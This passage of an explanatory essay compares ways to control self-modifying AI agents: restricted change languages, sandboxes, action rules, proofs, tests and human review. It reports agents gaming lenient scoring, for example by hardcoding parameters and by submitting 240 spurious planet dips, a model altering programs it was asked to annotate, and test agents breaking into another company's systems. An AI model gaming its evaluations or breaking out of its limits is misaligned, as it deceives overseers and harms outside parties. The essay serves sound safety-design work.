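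(*MermaidFlow* reports an average of 73.69 for ADAS, but ADAS's four scores average 73.19.) A supporter of restriction would expect this order. The likely reason for it is that a smaller share of the restricted attempts fails outright. Over 90% of MermaidFlow's workflows became valid Python, compared with about 50% of AFlow's. In twenty rounds, that gives MermaidFlow about 18 usable candidates and AFlow about ten.

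The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) likewise notes that, in general, a search gets very expensive when most candidates are invalid. *WirelessAgent++* (2026), which designs agents for wireless networks, credits its limited set of operators and tools with making the search manageable. *OptiMAS* (2026) argues that agents that rewrite their whole code base need strong coding models and often produce something that doesn't run, but that searches over workflows tend to chain together shallow agents from a fixed list of roles.

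But the systems in the table differ in more than their vocabulary. MermaidFlow generates four candidates per round and has a model pick the most promising one, so its two-point lead over AFlow could come from that selection. *AFlow* attributes ADAS's poor results to an inefficient search method. If so, the size of the language is only part of the explanation.

The labels "free" and "restricted" are also rough. Robeyns and colleagues point out that ADAS changes only one function, in a small language designed for describing prompting schemes. By contrast, *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes AFlow's workflows as Python classes, so AFlow's operators make some designs easier to write without excluding others. In MermaidFlow, the same GPT-4o mini translates the finished diagram into Python. The type rules hold for the diagram, but nothing guarantees that the Python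 matches it.

AFlow's lead over ADAS seems to shrink with newer models. With GPT-4o mini, AFlow beat ADAS by 5.9 points on HumanEval and 4.6 on MBPP. *SEW* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), whose current results use Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, reports a lead of 0.7 points with both models on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. On MBPP, the lead was 1.5 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 with GPT-5.3. The paper's own system, which builds workflows from scratch without ready-made operators, scored higher than AFlow in all four comparisons. AFlow has no LiveCodeBench result with either model because it got stuck running generated scripts with endless loops, which a step limit would have stopped.

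Two 2026 studies compare methods under more equal conditions. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) runs ADAS, AFlow and a third method on one shared harness to design agents for simulated environments. In one environment, AFlow's best design scored 0.430 and ADAS's scored 0.360. When the same designs were rerun, the scores fell to 0.387 ± 0.059 and 0.337 ± 0.025, and AFlow's design had also benefited from leaked evaluation information. The study treats the methods as different ways of searching and does not rank them. Because the methods share a harness, the result also gives little evidence about the effect of vocabulary.

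*ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang et al., 2026) compares several systems given the same models, tasks and limit of ten rounds. One could edit only a text document of skills, one could edit predefined parts of the harness, and others could edit all of the harness's code. The paper's own system, also called ADIAS, can edit everything and performed best, beating the strongest competitor by 25.2% on average. But it also keeps a record of recurring failures and the fixes it has tried for each, and removing parts of this machinery lowered performance by up to 40.7%. So two systems with equally unrestricted languages can perform very differently because one has a better search method.

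ADIAS may change any part of the harness, but at most three parts per revision, so that each result can be traced to the edit that caused it. Developers could adopt this limit whatever language their agent uses.

A fair test would vary only the language and keep the model, search method, budget and tasks the same, but none of these studies does this. The evidence suggests that a limited vocabulary helps a weak model find working designs in few attempts. It doesn't show whether restriction still helps strong models, or how much they lose by it.

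### How much testing each choice needs

One argument for restriction comes from learning theory and doesn't depend on any particular system. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; earlier titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*) examines when an agent that changes itself can still learn reliably from examples.

Suppose the help-desk agent may keep a list of order numbers and forward letters about those orders to staff. At the end of each month, it finds out which letters should have gone to staff and adds their order numbers to the list. The list then fits the past month perfectly, so the agent has improved by its own measure. But it has learned nothing that helps next month, when customers write about other orders.

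The guarantee at stake is *distribution-free PAC learnability* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). For any margin ε and risk δ, there must be a number of examples *m* that is enough for whatever kind of mail the help desk gets. After *m* examples, the chosen rule's error rate must be within ε of the best available rule's, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Whether such an *m* exists depends on the *VC dimension* of the available rules, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of letters that the rules can sort in every possible way. Lists of at most *k* order numbers have VC dimension *k*: they can sort any *k* letters about different orders as one likes, but they can't send *k* + 1 of them to staff. Let *G* be the set of all rules that the agent could ever reach by modifying itself. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if and only if

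VC(*G*) ≤ *K* for some finite *K*.

Without the bound, no number of examples is enough to ensure that the agent learns a good rule. For any number of examples *m*, there would be 2*m* letters that the reachable rules can sort in every possible way. Suppose the help desk receives only these letters, equally often, and a coin toss decides where each one belongs. The agent sees at most *m* of them. For each letter it hasn't seen, one reachable rule fits all the examples and sends the letter to staff, and another fits them equally well and doesn't. The agent can only guess, so on average it gets half of the unseen letters wrong. That is at least a quarter of all letters, even though some reachable rule makes no mistakes.

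If there is a bound, the sample error rate is close to the true error rate for all reachable rules at once, and the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to √((*K* + log(1/δ)) / *m*).

The bound on VC dimension has to cover all the rules the agent can reach, taken together. A single list of order numbers is one rule, so its VC dimension is 0, and each step the agent takes looks harmless. But the lists of all lengths together have infinite VC dimension. An admission check on one change at a time can't provide this guarantee unless it also keeps every change within a set that the developers fixed beforehand, as a small language for changes does.

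For a language that can reach *N* configurations, a standard formula gives a sufficient number of test letters:

*m* = ln(2*N*/δ) / (2ε²).

With this many letters, the measured failure rate of every configuration is within ε of its true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. So the developers can trust the result for the best-looking configuration even though the agent picked it from all *N*. For a margin of five percentage points and a risk of 5%:

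| What the agent may choose | Number of possibilities | Sufficient test letters |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, since the developers fixed everything | 1 | 738 |
| any configuration the five commands can reach | 8,192 | 2,540 |
| one prompt of 200 characters | about 10³⁹⁵ | 183,000 |
| one program of 10,000 bytes in any language | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 11 million |
| a program of any length | unlimited | no number is enough |

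This is probably the clearest way to measure how much more testing a less restricted language needs. A month's mail may be enough to test the five commands thoroughly, but not to give the same assurance for free text. The table also shows that the theorem's distinction between finite and infinite matters less than the size of the bound. Even unrestricted Python satisfies the theorem if programs have a maximum length, but testing it would take eleven million letters, more than any help desk has.

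Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule for accepting changes. A change must keep the agent within a family of bounded VC dimension and lower its error rate on separate test data by more than 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest improvement worth having. Then, with high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least τ, so if τ is one percentage point, an agent that starts with a 20% error rate can make at most 20 changes. The rule must be part of the trusted base.

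The theorem describes the worst case, and results are often better in practice. Large neural networks generalise far better than such bounds predict, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and SICA may have improved even though its 50 problems are far too few for a guarantee of this kind. The theorem also assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which isn't true of a help desk after a product launch or during an attack. Finally, the theorem concerns learning, not authority, so it doesn't exclude a rule that always pays the refund, which has VC dimension 0.

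*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) concludes more broadly that, because human corrections are also examples an agent learns from, an agent that enlarges itself without limit may satisfy each correction without generalising from it. The list of order numbers shows how this could happen. The theorem establishes only that it cannot be ruled out, and finding out how often it happens would take experiments.

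### Writing in an unfamiliar language

Somebody has to design a change language, and the model has to write in it. Models are trained on a lot of Python and very little of most other notations. *FLOW-BENCH* (2025) faced this problem with BPMN, a standard notation for business processes. One simple process took 3,151 characters in BPMN and 148 in Python, and on average the BPMN version was 25 times longer. *FLOW-BENCH* therefore has the model write Python, which is then translated into BPMN. Developers of a change language could do the same, as long as the admission check examines the translated program.

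*MermaidFlow* reports the opposite result, with GPT-4o mini producing working programs far more often through a small graph language than by editing Python directly. The two findings are compatible because BPMN is verbose and uncommon, while Mermaid is concise and popular for drawing diagrams. A small language with familiar syntax may be easier to write than Python because it offers fewer ways to make a mistake. The help desk's commands already have familiar syntax, since they look like Python function calls.

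There is less evidence about languages that a model has never seen. The closest measurements come from TACIT and LACUNA, which use capability-checked Scala. One system slightly outperformed ordinary tool calls, and the other did much worse than them.

Designers have to extend the language for each new field. MermaidFlow has a calculation node used only for mathematics problems and a test-running node used only for programming problems. *A²Flow* (2025) automates part of this work by extracting reusable operators from demonstrations. In a change language, these operators could become named combinations of existing commands. A command that can't be built from existing ones needs a host function, a list of permitted arguments, a way to undo it and a description for the model. None of these studies measured how many hours this work takes.

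### How eBPF outgrew its limits

eBPF, the Linux kernel's facility for running added programs, shows what can happen to a restricted language over a decade of heavy use. Before the kernel runs such a program, a *verifier* goes through its possible paths and tracks what each variable could contain. It rejects the program if any path might read memory outside the permitted areas, use a value that nothing has set, call a kernel function that this kind of program may not use, or fail to end. For example:

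```
i = one byte of a network packet    i is between 0 and 255
if i > 15: stop                     after this line, i is between 0 and 15
read table[i]                       accepted, since the table has 16 entries
```

Without the second line the verifier would reject the program, even if the programmer knew that the byte never exceeds 15.

When eBPF appeared in 2014, a program could have at most 4,096 instructions and no loops. Programmers soon worked around both limits by having the compiler write out a loop's body once for every iteration and by splitting long programs into several that jumped from one to the next. In 2019 the kernel's developers raised the limit to a million instructions for privileged users, counting every instruction the verifier examines along all paths. Later that year they permitted loops if the verifier could follow them to the end. The verifier steps through every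 iteration, so a loop of 1,000 iterations with ten instructions each uses about 10,000 of the million.

Even this was too little for long loops. Since 2022, programs have been able to call a kernel function that repeats code up to about eight million times, without the verifier having to follow each iteration. Every program still ends, but nesting two such loops allows 7 × 10¹³ iterations, which would take nearly 20 hours at one nanosecond each. The original limit of 4,096 instructions without loops also kept programs fast, which the newer rules no longer guarantee.

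The developers kept the language checkable by making the checker much more complicated. The verifier's main source file grew from around 2,000 lines to more than 20,000 in about ten years. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul found that the verifier miscalculated the possible range of some numbers. A program the verifier had approved could exploit this to read and write kernel memory. Newer kernels by default let only privileged users load eBPF programs, partly because of bugs like this and partly because of attacks that exploit the processor itself.

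The help desk's developers can expect similar pressure. If the agent keeps asking for a timeout of 45 seconds, they can add 45 to the list, which takes almost no work and leaves the checker as simple as before. Letting the agent write loops would be a much bigger change, because the checker would have to do more than look up words in a table. eBPF's programmers needed loops for tasks such as reading network packets of varying length, but an agent that mostly adjusts its own settings may never need them.

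## Comparison with sandboxes, runtime rules, proofs and tests

Developers can also let the agent write its changes in Python or another ordinary language and rely on a sandbox, runtime rules, proofs, tests or human reviewers to control them. Three changes to the help-desk agent show how these methods differ. Suppose the agent may write only in its own folder, `/agent`, and has one more command, `set_handler`, which determines where a type of request goes. One of the permitted handlers is `archive`, which stores newsletters and other mail that needs no answer.

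```
stray write:        open("/orders/prices.csv", "w").write(new_prices)
endless loop:       while True: search_manual("printer")
misrouted refunds:  set_handler(refund, archive)
```

One change to an agent accidentally overwrites the company's price list, another makes it repeat one search forever, and a third sends refund requests to an archive that nobody reads. A change language without loops or file access can't express the first two, but it can express the third as `set_handler(refund, archive)`.

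### Enclosures

In a container, the operating system gives ordinary processes a restricted view of the machine. On Linux, *namespaces* determine which files, network connections and other processes the container's processes can find, and *control groups* cap their memory and processor time. If the developers leave the order files out of the container, the stray write fails because the folder doesn't exist there. A control group that limits the endless loop to a tenth of a processor slows it but doesn't end it, so the developers also need a deadline.

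All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a bug in any part that a container can reach may let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware simulated by a program called a *hypervisor*. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break the hypervisor, which usually has much less code. Virtual machines generally need more memory than containers and take longer to start.

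*Software fault isolation*, which Robert Wahbe and colleagues described in 1993, encloses code inside a process that it shares with the host. The untrusted program gets its own segment of memory. Before every write, the compiler adds instructions that force the address *a* into that segment:

*a*′ = (*a* AND *m*) OR *b*

Here *b* is the start of the segment, and the mask *m* keeps only the part of the address that may vary within it. If a 16-megabyte segment starts at 5A000000 in hexadecimal, *m* is 00FFFFFF. A write to 7F001234, which belongs to the host, then goes to 5A001234. The program damages its own data, but not the host's. The same masking applies to jumps. A small checker can confirm that the finished code contains these instructions wherever it needs them, so nobody has to trust the compiler that added them.

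WebAssembly is a portable instruction format, originally for web browsers, with similar protection built in. Each program, or *module*, has its own memory, and trying to access anything outside it stops the program. A module can call only its own functions and those the host supplies, called *imports*. If no import writes files, the module can't write any, just as a change program can't call `delete_logs()`. But a module can loop forever unless the host's WebAssembly software counts its instructions, which some versions can do. A memory bug can also corrupt the module's own data.

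These enclosures work well for a search tool that the agent writes for itself, because the developers can limit the tool's reach without understanding its code. They do little to restrict changes to the agent itself, since the agent can still rewrite any harness files inside the enclosure. If the files are outside, the agent needs some way to submit changes, and the enclosure doesn't determine which changes the host system should accept.

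### Rules on actions

Other methods check what the agent does as it works. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. In their main example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, but a new employee might have the same name. The following rule, in slightly simplified notation, makes the agent ask first whenever the recipient isn't a verified family member:

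```
rule inspect_transfer
    trigger  Transfer
    check    not is_to_family_member
    enforce  user_inspection
end
```

The software intercepts each transfer, evaluates the condition and, if it is true, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the action, run a different one, or have a language model reconsider. A rule for the help desk's 50-euro limit would trigger on refunds, check the amount, and use `stop` to block any refund over the limit. Developers must trust the software that intercepts the actions and the function behind each condition. Although the rule language has a small vocabulary, functions such as `is_to_family_member` are written in ordinary code, which can contain errors.

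In tests, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents. They also prevented all hazardous actions in ten categories of household-robot tasks and all violations in the tested driving scenarios, with delays of milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 71% of the robot hazards and kept the car within the law in five of eight scenarios.

Rules go out of date when an agent gets new tools or a new model. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested expert-written AgentSpec rules on recorded sessions that people had labelled safe or unsafe. For code-writing agents, the rules raised 31 false alarms and missed one unsafe session. For household robots, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe sessions.

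AutoSpec revises the rules automatically. In one example, the starting rule flags every network call, so it stops nine harmless scripts that use a package manager (a program that installs software). AutoSpec looks for a condition that distinguishes these scripts from the unsafe ones, and adds an exception for package managers. The rule still misses a script that steals passwords by launching another program to reach the network, so AutoSpec adds a second rule for sessions that both read credentials and contact an outside computer. It searches for such conditions with inductive logic programming, which finds the simplest logical formula that fits a set of examples.

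The revised rules left two errors in the code sessions and seven in the robot sessions. The robot figures almost certainly include sessions from which AutoSpec learned, because they cover all 52 unsafe sessions in the dataset, although Ma and colleagues describe both sets of results as coming from separate test data. In another, more convincing experiment, which set aside 30% of the tasks, the rules reached F1 scores of 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one measure, with 1 as a perfect score.

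AutoSpec can add a condition to a rule, add an exception, drop a condition or add another rule. These edits amount to a change language for the agent's safeguards, and two of them can weaken a rule. Anyone who can label an unsafe session as safe can push AutoSpec towards an exception for it. The labels therefore belong in the trusted base, and the agent shouldn't supply them.

### Proof before change

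A much stricter idea is to accept a change only with a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical system that may rewrite any part of its own code, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The system tries to maximise its expected reward over the rest of its lifetime,

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

where *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t* and *T* is the last time step. Part of the initial software searches for pairs of a rewriting program and a proof. The proof must show that running the rewriting program now gives a higher *u* than leaving the software as it is. When the search finds such a pair, the system runs the rewriting program, which may even replace the proof search.

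If the system leaves its software alone, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. The *u* of waiting includes the value of that search, and a rewrite must have a higher *u* than waiting, so the system doesn't automatically accept the first small gain it can prove.

A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, but only with a very strong justification, whereas a change language allows any change within its limits, without requiring evidence that the change helps.

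The proofs depend on axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a particular two-bit input reads 11. Suppose the help desk's developers use 11 to mean that a customer is satisfied. If the environment allows an easier way to produce that signal than satisfying customers, a rewrite that uses it is provably useful, whether or not the customer is satisfied.

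Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. Some are unprovable in principle, because Kurt Gödel showed that any sufficiently strong and consistent formal system leaves some true statements unproved. Others would take too long to prove. In practice, a help desk couldn't prove that a timeout of 30 seconds is better than 10, because nobody has the axioms about customer behavior that the proof would need.

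*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, requires only a proof that a program is safe. The host publishes a safety policy, for instance that programs may write only to addresses from *start* up to *end*. The author of a program attaches a proof. For each write to an address *a*, the host derives from the code the condition

*start* ≤ *a* < *end*

and checks that the proof establishes it for every possible run. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program is still safe.

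This division of work would suit a self-modifying agent. The agent could find the proof, which can be hard, and the trusted base could stay small because checking a proof is mechanical. eBPF's verifier, by contrast, has to derive the safety argument itself. A policy that covers files would reject the stray write but accept the change that misroutes refunds, because changing a handler violates no rule about memory or files.

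### SEVerA

Language models make proofs harder, since nobody can prove what a model will write. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, avoid this problem by proving something about the code around each model call. Developers write a specification with two parts: Φ describes the valid inputs, and Ψ describes the permitted outputs. For an agent program *f*, the proof must establish that

for every input *x*: if Φ(*x*), then Ψ(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

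A planning model writes *f* in a subset of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program may call a language model only through a wrapper that works like this:

```
repeat up to 5 times:
    answer = model(prompt)
    if answer meets the contract: return answer
    add the failed conditions to the prompt
return fallback(input, answer)
```

Suppose the contract requires a number between *l* and *u*. If the model's last answer *y* is outside this range, the fallback returns min(max(*y*, *l*), *u*), which is the nearest permitted number. The verifier proves that the fallback always meets the contract. Every other answer has already passed the check, so the wrapped call meets the contract no matter what the model writes.

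The proof therefore still holds when developers train the model further. This is an advantage over change languages, which normally don't cover training. On a set of math word problems, training raised SEVerA's accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%, and no output violated the specification before or after training. The best earlier method reached 44.7%.

The verifier must also prove that the program ends. If it can't do so within a time limit, SEVerA rejects the program, so it would reject the endless loop. Rejected programs go back to the planning model with an error report, for up to ten rounds.

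The experiment closest to the help desk used the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench, with the small model Qwen3-8B:

| Agent | Retail tasks solved | Retail violations | Airline tasks solved | Airline violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model alone | 11.3% | 76.3% | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| Agent-C, an agent designed by hand | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% | 0% |
| SEVerA without the specification | 49.4% | 10.3% | 44.7% | 25.5% |
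| SEVerA | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% | 0% |

Violations are breaches of company policy, such as refunding an ineligible customer. The specification requires every tool call to pass a policy checker taken from Agent-C, so the proof shows that no tool call bypasses this checker, which works at run time. Whether the policy is right depends on the checker's rules.

The specification also seems to have helped with the tasks themselves, but the airline test was small. Its percentages correspond to 38 conversations, of which SEVerA solved 20 with the specification and 17 without it. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the specification removing bad programs from the search. That is plausible, and larger tests on other tasks also showed improvement with the specification.

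One of those tasks was to add annotations to programs so that Dafny could verify them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own broke the rules in 8.1% of cases on one benchmark, usually by changing the program it was supposed to annotate. SEVerA's specification forbids this, and SEVerA correctly annotated 97.0% of the programs, compared with 86.9% for the next-best system.

An agent with no violations can still perform poorly. SEVerA failed nearly half of the customer-service tasks, and the fallback alone solved only about 5% while obeying every rule. An agent that refuses all refunds would probably obey the rules too. Developers must also trust the Dafny verifier, the translation of the program into Python, and the descriptions of all library functions, none of which SEVerA verifies. The specification doesn't limit the number of model calls or the running time.

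### Tests, and an agent that edits its own harness

Testing a change on a copy is the most direct way to find out whether it works. Developers can run the copy on last week's mail, so they don't need axioms about customers. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with benchmark tests for much the same reason. But a test covers only the cases in it, and the agent may learn to satisfy the test instead of doing the job.

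*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system that combines tests with containers. Its research agent may edit its own prompts, tools, skills and notes, as well as the procedure that proposes such edits. Ganesan calls these files the *genome*. A separate part, the *kernel* (unrelated to an operating system's), contains the scoring programs, the budget and the code that accepts or rejects edits. The agents that work on research problems run in fresh containers without the kernel's files and normally without network access. The kernel scores their solutions in a different container, and no agent sees the hidden test data that some problems have.

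An edit to the genome has to pass these checks:

```
files      only genome files change, at most 12 of them,
           and the kernel's files stay identical byte for byte
quality    no drop of more than 0.03, on familiar or held-out tasks
cost       at most 1.5 times the current version's
surprise   a gain above 0.3 waits for a human
```

The last check is a sensible addition, since a very large gain may mean that the agent has found a fault in the scoring.

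This gate tested only one edit, which added four pieces of advice drawn from the system's earlier runs, such as not repeating failed searches. The score on familiar tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000, but the cost doubled, so the gate rejected the edit. All of the system's discoveries came from the original genome, so the experiment provides more evidence about containers and scoring than about self-modification.

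The scoring was the weak point. Agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within one round. In one task, they had to build the smallest neural network that adds ten-digit numbers. One agent cut the network's adjustable numbers from five to one in two and a half minutes by writing the other four into the program as constants. In a search for planets, an agent noticed that the scoring set no limit on one-off dips in a star's light and submitted 240 of them.

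Ganesan concedes that the hidden data were only as good as the scoring programs, two of which were exploitable for a full iteration before he fixed them. He saw no attempts to escape a container or read hidden data, but he didn't search the logs for them systematically.

A more instructive failure involved no cheating. In one run, an agent wrote its own scoring program for a problem about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that sort a list. Fewer comparisons are better, and the record was 180. The agent entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order:

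| Comparisons | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 180 (record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (would be a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

The kernel tested whether the program accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, which it did. A second agent then tried 23 invalid solutions, and the program rejected them all. Nobody compared two valid networks to see whether the better one scored higher, so the error went undetected. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, but if one had, the system would have treated it as a worse result and never reported it.

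### Human review

A person can notice problems that nobody thought to test. Ganesan had made the same mistake with a scoring range in an earlier task on chip design, and cancelled that run before any agent started. He also found that in two of the four cases where agents exploited the scoring, they had described the loophole in their notes or reports. Reading these would have been an easy way to catch it.

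Reviewers are slow, though, and they tend to read less carefully when nearly every change is fine, as when only one in 200 is harmful. A language with few commands helps because there is less to read. A three-line change program takes seconds to review, while a thousand lines of new Python could take a day. Reviewers also have to trust the description of what a command does. Someone who thinks `archive` forwards requests to the accounts department will approve the change that misroutes refunds.

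### How the three changes fare

| Method | Stray write | Endless loop | Misrouted refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| change language | has no command for it | has no loops, or aborts at the step limit | accepts |
| container or virtual machine | blocks, if the order files are outside | runs until a deadline | accepts |
| WebAssembly or fault isolation | blocks, if no host function writes there | runs, unless the host counts steps or sets a deadline | accepts |
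| rules on actions | blocks, if a rule covers file writes | blocks, if a rule limits repeated searches | accepts, unless a rule covers refund requests |
| proof | rejects, if the specification limits files | rejects, if the program must provably end | accepts, unless the specification names the right handler |
| test | catches, if the test checks the order files | catches with a deadline | catches, if the test follows a refund request to its destination |
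| human review | probably catches | probably catches in a short program | catches, if the reviewer knows what `archive` does |

The misrouted refunds get past so many methods because the change differs from a good one only in its meaning. Compare these two lines, the first of which is correct:

```
set_handler(refund, refund_desk)
set_handler(refund, archive)
```

Both lines are valid calls with permitted arguments. They write to the same configuration field, finish in one step and need the same authority. A method that checks only a change's form and the places it can reach must therefore accept both or reject both. Telling them apart requires knowing that refund requests should go to somebody who can pay them.

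Proofs, tests and rules can use this fact only if a developer writes it down. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that a change that passes any check has met only the requirements the check represents, which may leave out some that users have. The reversed score in Ganesan's system is an example. The scoring program was well formed and stayed inside its container, but no check required better networks to score higher.

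Once developers know about the problem, they can easily prevent it in a change language by removing `archive` from the list of permitted handlers for refunds. No change program can then cause this fault again. In unrestricted Python, the agent could still redirect refund requests in many other ways, and a test would have to catch each of them.

### Is isolation enough?

Developers have good reasons to skip the change language and run a general language in a strong sandbox instead. Models already write Python and shell commands well, and nobody has to predict which commands an agent will need. Virtual machines have been attacked and repaired for decades, whereas a new interpreter may contain undiscovered bugs, as Monty's did. If something goes wrong, the developers delete the machine and start again. This works well for mathematical research, where the agent needs no access to customers or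 money and a program can check its answer.

But a help-desk agent in a sealed machine can't read mail, look up orders or pay refunds. Useful code needs host functions, which connect it to the host system. Suppose the developers allow `read_mail`, `send_reply` and `pay_refund`. The agent can then run any computation, but it can affect the outside world only through `send_reply` and `pay_refund`. The developers have to decide which arguments these functions accept, just as they would for the commands of a small language, because a stronger virtual machine doesn't make a badly designed `pay_refund` safer.

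If the harness is outside the enclosure, changes to the agent need a connection too. That connection could accept any new version of the harness that passes a set of tests, as Ganesan's gate does, or it could accept only change programs. So the enclosure and the change language can be used together.

Even one narrow connection can cause trouble. Ganesan's agents exploited the scoring through the solutions they delivered, so they didn't have to leave their containers.

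Isolation can also fail outright. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). A change language alone would not have governed those actions, because an agent can attack another company's computers without changing itself. Preventing them requires limits on network access and on what the agent's tools may do.

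### Combining the methods

The methods work best together because they fail in different ways. Ma and colleagues place their rules in a series of five layers: training the model to behave well, rules on actions, neural networks that recognise dangerous behaviour, sandboxes, and human supervision. None of these layers deals specifically with changes to the agent itself, so a self-modifying agent also needs a gate for such changes.

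At the help desk, the change language would be that gate, keeping the agent from altering its logs, its limits or the interpreter. The interpreter should run in a container or a virtual machine to limit the damage if a change program exploits an interpreter bug. Proofs make the most sense for small parts that rarely change and that everything else depends on, such as the admission check. A proof that no change program can alter the list of permitted arguments would be valuable, and it wouldn't need any axioms about customers.

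The host system then tests each approved change on a copy of the agent, using last week's mail and a time limit. This catches changes that the language allows but that make the agent worse, such as a timeout that keeps customers waiting too long. A human reviews the few changes that add authority, such as `enable_tool(refund)`. Rules on actions still apply after a change takes effect, so if a harmless-looking change leads the agent to pay too many refunds, each payment is still subject to the 50-euro limit.

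Adding layers helps less when they miss the same harmful changes. Three methods that each miss 10% of harmful changes would together miss only 0.1% if their misses were independent, but often they aren't. A developer who forgets that refund requests must go to someone who can pay them will probably leave this requirement out of the specification, the test letters and the rules, so none of them will catch the misrouted refunds.

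It therefore helps to have one layer that doesn't depend on the developers' list of requirements. The host system could count how often customers write again about the same request, and alert a person when the number rises after a change. For the misrouted refunds, the alert would come after a few days. A developer could then restore the old handler from the saved field, but somebody would still have to answer the archived requests.
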